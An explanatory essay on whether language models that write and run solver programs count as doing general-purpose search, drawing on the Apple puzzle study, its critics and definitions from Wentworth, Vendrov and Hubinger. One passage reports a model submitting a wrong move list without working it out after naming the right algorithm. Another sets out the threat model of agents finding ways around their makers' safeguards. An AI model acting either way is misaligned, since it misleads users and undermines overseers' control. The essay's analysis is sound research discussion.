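# Whether writing and running a solver program counts as general-purpose search by a language model

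## The puzzle results and the question they raise

A language model that fails to write out a long puzzle solution move by move can often write a short computer program that produces the same solution. Researchers disagree about what this shows. Some say that a model that can also run the program has general-purpose search, roughly the ability to take almost any goal and find a plan that reaches it. Others credit the program and the computer, and think what matters is that the model fails without them. The disagreement sharpened in June 2025, when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that leading models failed completely on simple puzzles once the puzzles grew past a certain size.

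A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of writing, that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token. A token is a short piece of text. Common words are usually one token, while rare words are split into several. A reasoning model is a language model trained further, largely by rewarding correct answers, to write a long chain of intermediate text before it answers. Examples include OpenAI's o1 and o3, DeepSeek-R1 and the "thinking" versions of Anthropic's Claude. Researchers often measure reasoning effort by counting the tokens in the intermediate text.

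An interpreter is software that runs the code a model writes and returns the output to it. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) describes the usual loop. At each turn, the model produces either ordinary text or code. Text joins the record so far. Code runs in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, which returns the printed output or an error message, and the model continues from there. Variables persist between turns, so the model can build on earlier computations. Without code, the model has to work in text alone. An interpreter is useful because, as *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes, models are often good at proposing steps of reasoning but unreliable at carrying out exact computation.

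### Four puzzles

Shojaee and colleagues chose puzzles because they distrusted the standard mathematics tests. On the AIME, an American school competition, models did worse on the 2025 problems than on the 2024 ones, although human contestants did better in 2025. This suggests that some of the 2024 problems were in the models' training data. A puzzle can be made larger, which lengthens its solution without changing its logic, and the instructions can state every rule a solver needs. Using puzzles avoids only part of the problem, because Shojaee and colleagues think that standard solution programs for all four puzzles are probably in the training data too.

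Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and n disks of different sizes, which start on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. A player moves one disk at a time, always from the top of a stack, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The goal is to move the whole stack to the third peg. The player must move the top n − 1 disks to the second peg, then the largest disk to the third, then the n − 1 disks on top of it. Someone who has seen this pattern needs no trial and error. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution has 2^n − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

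Checker Jumping takes place on a row of 2n + 1 cells, with n red checkers on the left, n blue ones on the right and one empty cell between them. A checker may only slide forward into the empty cell or jump forward into it over one checker of the other colour. The goal is to swap the colours, which takes (n + 1)^2 − 1 moves. Every red checker has to pass every blue one, which takes n^2 jumps, and the remaining distance takes 2n slides. With four checkers on each side, the total is 24 moves. Because checkers cannot move back, one wrong slide can leave the checkers stuck, so a solver who does not know the pattern has to look ahead.

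In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents must cross a river in a boat that cannot travel empty. No actor may be with another actor's agent, on either bank or in the boat, unless the actor's own agent is also there. The boat holds two people when there are two or three pairs, and three people when there are more. Three pairs need 11 crossings.

Blocks World starts with n lettered blocks in two stacks and an empty space for a third. Only the top block of a stack can move. The goal is to build a single pile that alternates between blocks from the two original stacks. With four blocks, if A is under B in one stack and C is under D in the other, the final pile must be D, B, C, A from the bottom. The number of moves grows roughly in proportion to n, while the number of possible arrangements grows far faster.

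### The test and its results

Each prompt gave the rules, a small example and a starting position, and asked for the complete list of moves in a fixed notation. In Hanoi, [1, 0, 2] meant "move disk 1 from peg 0 to peg 2". A script extracted the list from the model's answer, and a simulator for that puzzle ran the moves, checking each one against the rules. One illegal move made the whole answer fail. A solution could be longer than necessary as long as it worked.

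Shojaee and colleagues, who presented their work at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without the reasoning training. Where only the final answer mattered, they added OpenAI's o3-mini at two effort settings and a smaller model distilled from R1. They analysed 25 samples per model for each puzzle at each size, and allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens. They deliberately gave the models no interpreter or other tools, because they wanted to assess how models understand a problem and carry out steps, regardless of how software might affect the final answer. In a revision responding to critics, they dropped Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs.

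On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. Past a certain size, which varied with the model and the puzzle, both kinds scored at or near zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its attempts with eight disks and none with nine.

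Solution length does not explain which puzzles the models failed. They solved more than half of the Hanoi instances that needed about a hundred moves, yet consistently failed River Crossing and Checker Jumping instances that needed a small fraction of that. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect on five-disk Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed three-pair River Crossing, which takes 11, making errors as early as the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the training data contained fewer River Crossing examples. They reject the idea that River Crossing is the harder search, because there are far fewer possible 11-move sequences than sequences as long as a 255-move Hanoi solution. But that comparison counts every sequence a blind search might try, and a solver that knows the Hanoi algorithm doesn't need to search through them.

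The authors also recorded where each solution first went wrong. The first illegal move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight disks, and around move 100 of 1,023 with ten. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 with ten disks but made an error before move 50 with twelve. A solver that applied one method with a steady error rate should get about equally far with either number of disks, so the authors take this as a sign that the models did not apply their strategies consistently across sizes.

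Reasoning effort, measured in intermediate tokens, also rose with the size of the puzzle but began to fall close to the point where accuracy collapsed, even though most runs were well short of their token limit. The drop was steepest in o3-mini and mildest in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The authors infer that there is a limit on how far this kind of reasoning can scale, but critics dispute this.

The study also extracted candidate solutions from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's intermediate text. On easy puzzles, a correct candidate tended to appear early, after which the model went on producing wrong ones. On harder puzzles, the correct candidate came late, after many wrong ones. Beyond the collapse point, no correct candidate appeared, and the model often stuck with an early mistake. These traces are the closest the study comes to showing search in the everyday sense, since the model proposed, checked and dropped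 options, but it checked them poorly. In one trace, for River Crossing with only two pairs, the model reported rule violations in several legal positions, then missed a real violation and submitted the faulty solution as correct.

Shojaee and colleagues were most surprised by what happened when they put the solution method into the prompt. For Hanoi, they supplied the recursive procedure described above as pseudocode, which is a program sketched in near-ordinary language. For Checker Jumping, they supplied a procedure that tries each legal move in turn and backs up from dead ends. Accuracy did not improve on either puzzle and still collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes. Because finding a method should take more work than following one, they conclude that the models are weak at executing logical steps as well as at discovering them. The Hanoi result is stronger evidence for this because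 the Hanoi procedure dictates every move. The Checker Jumping procedure is itself a search, so a model that follows it by hand has to carry out the whole search in text. Shojaee and colleagues did not try the experiment on the other two puzzles.

All of these figures come from models from around the start of 2025, each writing its solution in one go. The collapse points have since moved. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) also withheld tools and put a solution strategy in the prompt, but it wrapped the model in software that prompted it for a few moves at a time and took a vote when its answers disagreed. With this setup, GPT-5.2 solved Checker Jumping with 17 checkers a side, or 323 moves, in 80% of runs. The older o4-mini solved it with 13 a side, or 195 moves, in 76%. Because the prompt gave both models the strategy, these numbers measure how reliably a model can carry out a plan and are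 weak evidence of whether it could have found one.

### A program in a few lines

The procedure that the models could not follow by hand past eight or nine disks is a short program. In Python it looks like this:

```
def hanoi(n, source, target, spare):
    if n == 0:
        return
    hanoi(n - 1, source, spare, target)
    print(n, source, target)
    hanoi(n - 1, spare, target, source)
```

Ask it for 15 disks and it prints all 32,767 moves, without error, in well under a second on an ordinary computer.

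Models of the same generation can write such a program. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply to the Apple study, Lawsen (2025) asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 for a Lua function that would print the 15-disk Hanoi solution. He reports "very high accuracy" from answers of under 5,000 tokens. He estimates that each move takes ten tokens, so listing every move would have taken about 330,000. The reply is weak evidence by itself, because Lawsen ran too few trials for proper statistics, Claude Opus did most of the writing, and timkellogg.me's *Bluesky Thread* (2025) quotes him as saying that he had intended "obvious satire". But its main observation holds up. In *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, Song, Yue and Zhang (2025) gave models a real interpreter and got working Hanoi programs from all four that they tested. They also point out that Hanoi is a common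 exercise for beginning programmers.

### Four questions

The contrast between the failed list and the working program raises a four-part question, and answering yes to one part does not settle the others.

Does writing a solver program count as search? Search here means finding a plan that meets a goal among many candidates, whether by trying them, splitting the problem or ruling candidates out. The Hanoi program above prints the one sequence its recipe allows, without trying alternatives. A program for River Crossing would more likely try different boatloads, record the positions it had already reached and back up when stuck. It would do this while running, and it remains open whether the model did anything similar while writing the code or reproduced a routine from a textbook.

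The results on these four puzzles don't settle whether the search is general, because the puzzles are old and well documented, and a system could solve them with a stored method for each. A better test would be a problem that nobody had written up, where the model had to work out the possible states, the allowed moves and how a program could check for success. Researchers call this step formalization, and a puzzle prompt that states every rule already does much of it.

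The puzzle results raise the question of whether the search is the model's own when it solves a puzzle by writing and running a program. For 15-disk Hanoi, the model writes perhaps a hundred tokens of code and the interpreter computes the moves. Shojaee and colleagues think tests of reasoning should keep tool use separate. Song and colleagues object that it is impractical to expect people to solve very long recursive tasks entirely in their heads, and see no reason to hold models to that standard. More puzzle data would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about whether to test the model alone or the model with its tools.

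The answer may affect how dangerous we should expect AI agents to be. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by acting on software or on the world. Some arguments that agents could do serious harm assume a system that can find a plan for almost any goal. If such a system is given a badly chosen goal, it may find effective means that its makers never foresaw, including ways around their safeguards if those help reach the goal. These arguments apply much less to a system that can only repeat plans from its training. Taken alone, the Apple results look like evidence that language models are of this weaker kind. But the people who deploy agents routinely give them code interpreters. If a model can plan for a wide range of goals with the help of programs it writes, it may matter little to anyone harmed that the model could not have done so in text. Even then, puzzle scores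 measure only the ability to find plans, not a disposition to carry out harmful ones.

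## What general-purpose search means

Whether a model that writes a solver has searched depends on what "search" means, and people who work on AI safety use the word in different ways. While discussing a proposal for making AI systems safe, John Wentworth noticed that people who doubted it were picturing what he calls "babble and prune", in which a system generates candidate solutions, throws out the unpromising ones and repeats. He responded with a broader definition in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), posted under the name johnswentworth. By this definition, a general-purpose search process accepts any problem or goal from a "fairly broad range" and produces a plan that solves the problem or does well by the goal's standard.

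Under this definition, the process can arrive at the plan by any method. The plan's consequences matter only for judging whether the process works, which an observer does by checking whether the plan would meet the goal.

### Breadth, new goals and subproblems

The requirement that general-purpose search work on many kinds of problems is based on what people can do. Wentworth lists jobs that one of the people behind the forum LessWrong did over a couple of years, including finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipping books abroad in time for Christmas, dealing with neighbours' complaints about a party and setting the forum's moderation policies. He did most of these jobs only once, so he can't have had a practised routine for each.

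Wentworth doesn't say how broad a range of problems a process must handle to count as general-purpose search. He doesn't require it to solve every problem that someone could state, because that task is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. He also separates planning from the rest of problem-solving, such as gathering information, keeping an accurate picture of the situation and carrying out the plan. A system could therefore have general-purpose search and still carry out its plans badly, so a model's failure to write out a thousand moves doesn't by itself show that it lacks general-purpose search.

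A process is retargetable if it accepts many goals and changing only the goal changes the plan it returns. Wentworth's example is A*, a standard route-finding algorithm that takes any start and end point on a map. To get from Los Angeles to Seattle, it finds routes from Los Angeles to places on the way, such as San Francisco, Sacramento or Portland, and builds on those rather than generating whole routes and comparing them. Finding each of these shorter routes is also a route-finding problem, so the same procedure can solve it with a different end point.

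This is recursion, and it makes retargetability useful even to a system with only one final goal, because each subproblem has its own goal. Wentworth expects training to favour such a procedure, since one method reused on every subproblem takes up less space than a separate method for each. The short Hanoi program is a simple example, since it calls itself to move a smaller stack to a different peg. But it can only move stacks of disks, so a very narrow program can be both recursive and retargetable.

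People also narrow their options by thinking about constraints. In Wentworth's example of planning a trip to the grocery store, the planner decides on a time first because the calendar is tight, and leaves the choice of store for later because there are a dozen around town. Frozen food has to go straight home, which suggests going at the end of the day. Each of these thoughts rules out a huge number of possible trips without the planner having to imagine any of them in full.

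Leon Lang, commenting on the post, asked whether the babbling was still happening out of sight. When a website shows which stores are open, a computer somewhere has still gone through a database to find them. Wentworth replied that generating and testing is fine for small subproblems, and that most of the work is reducing a big problem to small ones. A plan with ten choices and ten options for each has ten billion versions, but if the choices don't affect one another, a planner can settle them one at a time and look at only a hundred options.

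### Where heuristics come from

Few problems split that neatly, so an efficient search usually needs heuristics, meaning rules or estimates for deciding which options to look at first. Heuristics tend to be specialized, which is a problem for the idea of general-purpose search. Distance to the destination is a useful guide when driving, for example, but not when moderating an online debate. If someone had to supply new heuristics for every new kind of goal, the search would be efficient only for the kinds of goals they had covered.

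Wentworth's main answer is that there are general methods for making heuristics, and the best understood is problem relaxation. The solver ignores most of a problem's constraints, solves the easier problem that remains, and uses that solution as a guide to the full problem.

In a maze, for example, the solver ignores the walls, which are the constraint that makes the problem hard. The shortest path to the exit is then a straight line. If the exit is three squares east and four squares north, the line has length √(3² + 4²) = 5. The solver can't walk along this line, but its length is useful as a minimum. Putting the walls back can't shorten the path, so the true distance is at least 5.

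A* uses such estimates to decide where to explore. For every square it has reached, it adds the length of the path so far to the straight-line distance still to go, and it continues from the square with the lowest total. Suppose it has reached one square in 6 steps with 5 units left to the exit, and another in 4 steps with 10 units left. The totals are 11 and 14, so it continues from the first square. If that corridor is a dead end, it goes back to the other. The estimate affects only the order of exploration, and because it never exceeds the true distance, A* still finds a shortest path.

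The same method works for the grocery trip. The planner first ignores every constraint except the need for enough time, finds the few gaps in the calendar, and only then considers the frozen food and the car's fuel tank. Relaxation doesn't depend on anything specific to mazes or shopping, so Wentworth treats it as proof that general-purpose generators of heuristics exist.

He adds that heuristics usually depend more on the environment than on the goal. Picking a time slot first helps a busy person plan a meeting, a workout or a film. Straight-line distance is a useful heuristic for finding routes between most pairs of towns on a road map. A system that stays in one environment can therefore reuse a small set of heuristics for many goals instead of making new ones each time. Nathan Helm-Burger, another commenter, suggested testing whether an agent can generate new heuristics for a task or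 only reuses a few old ones. He expected an agent that can generate them to cope far better with unfamiliar problems.

Stored solutions also help with search. Wentworth doesn't call them heuristics, because they mostly make a search faster without steering it. Lucius Bushnaq objected that stored solutions and heuristics belong together, since both involve looking for an easier related problem, either one with fewer constraints or one whose answer the solver already knows. Either way, remembering solutions is an ordinary part of general-purpose search. A system that recalls a textbook recipe can still meet the definition, as long as it can do more than recall recipes.

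### Narrower accounts

Wentworth was partly answering Ivan Vendrov, who had described a program as more search-like if it is "enumerating possible actions and evaluating their consequences". Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, defines search as evaluating a number of candidates before returning the best one, and counts a process as more search-like the more candidates it evaluates. His central examples are A* and gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, which repeatedly adjusts a network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. His counter-example is a thermostat, which compares the actual temperature with the desired one and switches the heating on or off without considering alternatives.

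Vendrov and Wentworth agree about A* and gradient descent, but they disagree about how search-like human problem-solving is. Vendrov estimates that a person solving a problem directly evaluates perhaps a few dozen possibilities and otherwise relies on abstractions and analogies, which he calls "not very search-like". Wentworth treats people as the model of general-purpose search and enumeration as its crudest and least efficient form.

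Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) give a stricter account, influential in AI safety, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" of possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective. The objective must be "explicitly represented within the system". They call a trained neural network that fits this description a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" was coined as the opposite of "meta"), to distinguish it from the training process, which is also an optimizer.

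Hubinger and colleagues use a bottle cap to illustrate what the definition leaves out. The cap keeps water in the bottle very well, but it doesn't search for ways to do so, because its designer already did that. They place most image-classifying networks in the same category, since training has tuned these networks to make few errors and the networks generally don't optimize anything themselves.

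Evan Hubinger later told the podcast AXRP (2021) that optimization is "notoriously difficult to define" and that the definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization* was deliberately "very mechanistic". The paper acknowledges in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for the danger it describes, a system that pushes the world towards a coherent but unsafe goal. In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski raises a related objection to reserving the word "optimization" for selection, which is roughly search in Vendrov's sense. He distinguishes selection from control, which is what a thermostat does.

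### Matrix inversion and the word "planning"

An obvious objection to Wentworth's definition is that it is too broad. Oliver Sourbut gives the example of fitting a straight line to measurements so that the sum of the squared errors is as small as possible. With the measurements arranged in a matrix X and a list y, the best coefficients are (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, which a computer can calculate by inverting one matrix and doing some multiplication. This method accepts endlessly many data sets and returns the best-scoring solution for each without considering any alternatives. Vendrov had already raised much the same problem with Gauss-Jordan elimination, a step-by-step procedure for solving linear equations. He thought it "quite strange" to call this a search algorithm.

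Sourbut allows that the words "fairly broad range" might exclude matrix inversion, but he would prefer a definition that excluded it directly. He would do this by requiring the process to weigh proposals. In his breakdown of the line-fitting case, a person notices what kind of problem it is, recalls matrix inversion as a method for that kind, judges that it will work, and applies it. The inversion itself is only a powerful heuristic, and any search would be in recalling and judging the method.

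On this account, a single proposal can count as search if the person could have rejected it. For example, inverting the matrix becomes too slow when there are very many coefficients to fit, and a competent person would notice this and propose something else. This explains why an expert who goes straight to the right method can still be searching. However, applying the account requires knowing what the person would have done if the proposal had looked bad, which we can't learn from one successful answer.

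In the comments on Vendrov's post, someone raised a similar complaint, that Wentworth's description seemed to cover even lookup tables, which are stored lists of questions and answers. Wentworth replied that it excludes methods specific to a small number of problems. That rules out matrix inversion, which solves only linear problems. It deals less well with a large collection of narrow methods, none of which involves weighing options, plus a simple rule for choosing among them. Wentworth's definition would count a large enough collection as general-purpose search, while Sourbut's would depend on whether the rule ever involved weighing one method against another.

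In the comments on Wentworth's post, Alex Turner suggested the name "general-purpose planning", since a goal goes in and a plan comes out. "Search" brings to mind textbook algorithms such as A*, or breadth-first search, which examines every option one step away before looking two steps away. Turner then partly withdrew the suggestion because "planning" is also the name of a subfield of AI and has its own unwanted associations. Wentworth replied that he wanted readers to think of the textbook algorithms, because they too work through subproblems and heuristics and look little like babble and prune. Turner said this left him confused about what the post was arguing. The exchange didn't settle the terminology, but it showed that Wentworth sees A* and human planning as closely related.

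### Where the search runs

Wentworth defines general-purpose search by its input, a goal, and its output, a plan. The work in between could happen inside a neural network, in text that a model writes and rereads, in a program on another computer, or in any combination of these. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure, by "what algorithm it is physically implementing", and explicitly exclude input-output behaviour as a criterion. On their account, a system that gets perfect plans from somewhere else is not an optimizer. Much of the disagreement over whether a model that writes and runs a solver is doing general-purpose search depends on which kind of definition one uses.

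The two kinds don't always coincide, because a process can show the results of a search without searching. Vendrov discusses AlphaZero, a system that plays chess and Go. At full strength, it examines tens of thousands of positions before each move. It also contains a network that suggests moves in a single pass, which its makers trained to imitate the outcome of the larger search. Vendrov expects that the network alone isn't searching, but says he is unsure.

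Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking when the optimization happens in such cases. They measure optimization in bits, with one bit for each halving of the remaining options, so picking one plan out of 1,024 takes ten bits. Either the training process optimizes in advance and produces a set of well-tuned rules, or the trained system optimizes afresh for each problem. Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, but the best chess and Go programs of the time relied on search while playing.

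A toy model in the paper shows why variety matters. Let P be the total optimization that training can supply, and N the number of situations that each need a different policy. Let x be the optimization that the trained system does for itself in each situation, and f(x) what training must spend to build a system capable of that. Each situation then receives

(P − f(x))/N + x.

Suppose P is 1,000 bits, and building the ability to do 10 bits of search uses 200 of them. With ten situations, a system without search gets 1,000/10 = 100 bits in each, while a system with search gets 800/10 + 10 = 90, so building in search isn't worthwhile. With a hundred situations, the figures are 10 and 18, so the system with search does better. If this model is roughly right, competence across a very wide range of problems is some evidence that a system searches when it receives a problem, but not evidence about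 which component does the searching. According to the same paper, the learned part of a system has less need to develop a search algorithm if engineers build one in by hand.

Vendrov doubts that the argument applies to today's networks. Search uses computing time and memory, and gradient descent has to find something that works within fixed limits on both. The result might be a bundle of heuristics with no search in it. Human programmers, by contrast, in his view look for the shortest program that solves a problem exactly, and usually end up with an explicit search. If he is right, we should find search more readily in code than in the networks that write it. His view shifted after he read Wentworth's post, where he commented that general methods for making heuristics are a strong argument for expecting something like A* inside trained systems. He still rejected the claim that training favours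 compact programs.

*Searching for Search* (2022), a post written at the AI safety company Conjecture, explains why it is hard to look inside a network and tell whether it is searching. The post starts from Alex Flint's purely behavioural definition of an optimizing system as one that reliably moves towards a small set of target states from many starting points, despite disturbances. This definition is too broad when applied to what happens inside a network. It would include an image classifier, which turns a vast range of possible pictures into a single label, layer by layer, though hardly anyone would say that the classifier is searching for the label.

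It's also unclear what an investigator should look for. A chess player may search over threats, asking which ones any good plan must deal with, before considering a complete line of play. An investigator who looked only for candidate moves inside a chess network could miss this kind of search. A positive finding can also mislead. Researchers have trained simple detectors that pick out "king safety" from AlphaZero's internal activity, but such a detector might be responding to the number of pieces left on the board, which tends to vary with king safety.

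*Searching for Search* gives one firm reason to expect limits on internal search. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, passes information through a fixed number of layers for each token it predicts, and no layer can send information back to itself. A long search, in which each step depends on the last, won't fit into one pass through the layers. But that limit applies to each token separately, so a reasoning model, which writes thousands of tokens and reads them back as it goes, can spread a longer search over its text.

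### Four tests and three simple cases

These definitions yield four tests. The first is breadth, the range of problems for which a system can produce plans, particularly problems for which it has no stored method. The second is retargetability, whether it produces a suitable new plan when only the goal changes. The third is whether it splits a problem into subproblems and works out its own heuristics for where to look first, or depends on someone else to have done so. The fourth is location, meaning which component narrows the options down to a plan, and when. An outsider can judge breadth and retargetability by posing problems, but judging the other two usually takes some knowledge of how the system gets from a problem to a plan.

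A route finder running A* on a road map can be retargeted to any place on the map. It solves many subproblems, but its heuristic, straight-line distance, came from a programmer. The search happens in the program as it runs, where anyone can observe it. Wentworth, Vendrov and Hubinger and colleagues would all call this search. It isn't general-purpose search, because it only finds routes. A programmer can apply it to a surprisingly wide range of other problems by describing them as maps, with each position in a puzzle as a town and each legal move as a road. But then the programmer has done the formalization, so much of the breadth comes from the programmer.

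A lookup table could replace the route finder by listing the best route for every pair of towns. For 1,000 towns, it would have 999,000 entries. On the original map, it would give the same answers as the route finder, and it would seem retargetable because it would return a correct route for each new destination. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* points out that no finite number of questions and answers can by itself rule out a table. But a table needs room for every entry, so a program too small to hold all the answers it has given can't be just a table. It could still be using a direct calculation, such as matrix inversion, instead of searching.

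The route finder and the table also differ when the map changes. If a road closes, the route finder computes a way around it, while the table still gives the old route. Storing routes for every possible map soon becomes impractical, because 50 roads that may each be open or closed make more than a million billion different maps. The table doesn't split up problems or use heuristics. Whoever compiled it did the searching before anyone asked for a route, which is why Hubinger and colleagues hold that a model that merely stores an output for every input can never be a mesa-optimizer.

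A person planning a trip does well on breadth, since the same person can also plan a wedding or a house move. If the trip is now to the cinema, they still find a free evening first and change the rest of the plan. They break the problem up without help and invent their own rules of thumb. The location of the search is less clear. Much of the planning happens in the person's head, but even Wentworth's grocery shopper checks a calendar, and most people would let a phone choose the roads. The phone then runs a real search, quite possibly using a relative of A*, and we would ordinarily still say that the person planned the trip. How much of the planning they did depends on what they had worked out before using the phone. They might have chosen the day, the shop and the order of the errands, or only typed in an address.

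## Listing a long solution and finding one

To pass the Apple test, a model had to find a plan and then write out every move correctly. A wrong answer could come from a failure at either step, but only a failure to find a plan is evidence that the model lacks general-purpose search in Wentworth's sense.

### Which puzzles call for search

The Tower of Hanoi requires very little search. Besides the recursive procedure, there is a rule for even numbers of disks that involves no planning. Every other move shifts the smallest disk one peg to the right, or from the third peg back to the first. Each move in between is the only legal one that leaves the smallest disk in place. The position and the previous move therefore always determine the next move. If a model has learned either method and still produces a faulty list of moves, it has failed to carry out a plan it already had.

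River Crossing is different. With three pairs and a boat for two, the standard solution takes 11 crossings, six over and five back. Every trip over is full, so 12 passengers go across. Only six people need to be there at the end, so six passengers must come back, and one of the five return trips has to carry two of them. A solver that judged each crossing by how many people it left on the far bank would avoid that trip. A solver without a stored solution has to try it anyway or work out why nothing else can succeed.

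Whether Blocks World needs search depends on the scoring. A simple method always works on Apple's version. The player takes blocks alternately from the two stacks and builds a pile in the empty space. The player then moves the pile one block at a time to the second space, which turns it upside down, and back to the first space the same way, which restores the order. With four blocks this takes 12 moves. An eight-move solution also exists, and finding the fewest moves means comparing alternatives. Shojaee and colleagues describe the objective as the fewest moves, but their simulator accepted any legal route to the goal.

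Lawsen makes a similar distinction in his reply to the Apple study. He marks Hanoi as needing no search, with a branching factor of 1 (one option to consider at each step), and marks River Crossing and Blocks World as needing search. Hanoi's rules allow two or three moves in every position, so the factor is 1 only for a solver that already knows the procedure. Lawsen also labels River Crossing NP-hard and puts Blocks World in PSPACE, a class that includes problems thought to be harder still. These labels describe how difficulty grows as puzzles get larger without limit, so they are little help in judging a puzzle with three pairs or four blocks.

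### How small errors add up

If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the other moves, its chance of writing n moves without error is p^n. At 99.9% accuracy per move, an eight-disk list is correct about 77% of the time and a ten-disk list about 36% of the time. The table also covers a slightly less accurate model and gives the length of each list, assuming ten tokens per move.

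| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Success at 99.9% per move | Success at 99.33% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% | 81% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 88% | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% | 18% |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 60% | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% | 0.1% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% | almost 0 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% | almost 0 |

The last column roughly matches DeepSeek-R1's scores of 18.2% with eight disks and zero with nine. Each extra disk doubles the list of moves, so a model with a steady error rate of 0.67% per move would solve about 3% of nine-disk puzzles, and in 25 attempts it would score zero more than 40% of the time. A sudden drop from some success to none therefore doesn't show that the model hit a new kind of obstacle at nine disks.

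A steady error rate doesn't fit all the results, though. An average first mistake around move 45 with eight disks implies that the model gets about 2% of its moves wrong. A first mistake around move 100 with ten disks implies about 1%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's early mistakes with twelve disks imply 2% or more. First mistakes vary a lot by chance, but with 25 attempts at each size, chance would usually produce a smaller gap. This somewhat supports Shojaee and colleagues' claim that the models don't apply one method consistently across sizes.

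They also checked whether the errors came from randomness in how models choose their words. This randomness is controlled by a setting called temperature, and at temperature zero the model always picks the token it rates most likely. DeepSeek-R1 did no better at this setting. It failed completely at eight disks, and its score on four-block Blocks World fell from 44.1% to 0%. Random word choice is therefore an unlikely cause, but errors could still be accumulating, because the token a model rates most likely can be wrong. The Hanoi check is also very small. Each number of disks has only one starting position, so a model without randomness gives nearly the same list of moves every time, and one mistake in that list means a score of zero.

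Lawsen does the same calculation for tokens. At 99.99% accuracy per token, an answer of 10,000 tokens has less than a 37% chance of being perfect, and at 99.9% the chance is under 0.005%. He objects to treating this as a limit on reasoning, because the calculation assumes that a model can't notice its mistakes and adapt. A reasoning model can correct a draft before submitting it. How much this helps depends on how well it checks its work, and the traces in the Apple study show Claude 3.7 Sonnet checking badly.

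### Running out of room, and giving up

Lawsen's main explanation for the Hanoi failures was that the models ran out of tokens. At ten tokens a move, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows 6,400 moves, which is enough for 12 disks but not for 13. The move list for eight disks would fit 25 times over, so the limit can't by itself explain failures near eight disks.

In the version of his reply dated 10 June 2025, Lawsen got a much tighter limit by assuming that a model writes out the whole list again at every step. N disks then take about 5(2^N − 1)^2 tokens, plus a constant. Apple did prompt the model to give a complete list with each solution it explored while thinking, but not with each move. The formula also doesn't yield the limits Lawsen reports. It gives about 81,000 tokens for seven disks and 325,000 for eight, so a 64,000-token limit would stop a model after six disks, while he writes that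 it would stop after seven or eight. Lawsen later described the piece as satire, which makes these errors less surprising.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that the first illegal move usually came long before the end of the list. Running out of tokens would cut the list off partway, but it would not explain an illegal move such as placing a large disk on a small one at move 45.

Some models stopped deliberately. Lawsen quotes an answer from another user's rerun of the Hanoi test: "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." Another critic who reran it found that from nine disks upwards, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would respond that the list was too long to write by hand, give the correct algorithm, and then submit a wrong list in the requested format without working it out. The Apple researchers kept only answers in the requested format, so a list like that would probably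 have counted as a real attempt. Deliberate stopping is a good explanation for the drop in reasoning effort on large puzzles but a poor one for failures on short puzzles, such as River Crossing with 11 moves or Checker Jumping with 24.

The critics had a stronger case about the larger River Crossing puzzles. With a boat for three, no more than five pairs can get across. Lawsen pointed out that the original study included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, and marked every answer to them as a failure. The final version leaves those puzzles out, so every remaining puzzle has a solution. Shojaee and colleagues explain that the puzzle changes at six pairs, where the best boat size is four, but they don't explicitly say that they had set impossible puzzles. The correction removes some misleading zero scores but doesn't change the main River Crossing result, because the models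 mostly failed from three pairs onwards.

### Asking for a few moves at a time

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested whether asking for shorter answers would fix the failures on Hanoi, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for a fixed number of moves at a time and started each request from the position the last answer had reached. In ten trials for each size from three to ten disks, the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. This is evidence against the output limit as an explanation, but accumulating errors could still explain the failures, since the model had to get all 255 moves of the eight-disk puzzle right and nothing in the setup corrected mistakes.

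In a variation, two copies of the model took turns proposing moves. They did worse and struggled with as few as four disks. Most of these runs contained no illegal moves, but the copies moved disks back and forth without reaching the goal.

Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, asked models for one move at a time. The models had a tool that moved a disk, blocked illegal moves and reported the new position, but they couldn't run code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 failed on smaller puzzles than when they listed the whole solution at once. They got caught in loops. With eight disks, when a model returned to an earlier position, it repeated its earlier moves about 40% of the time, although it could see its whole history.

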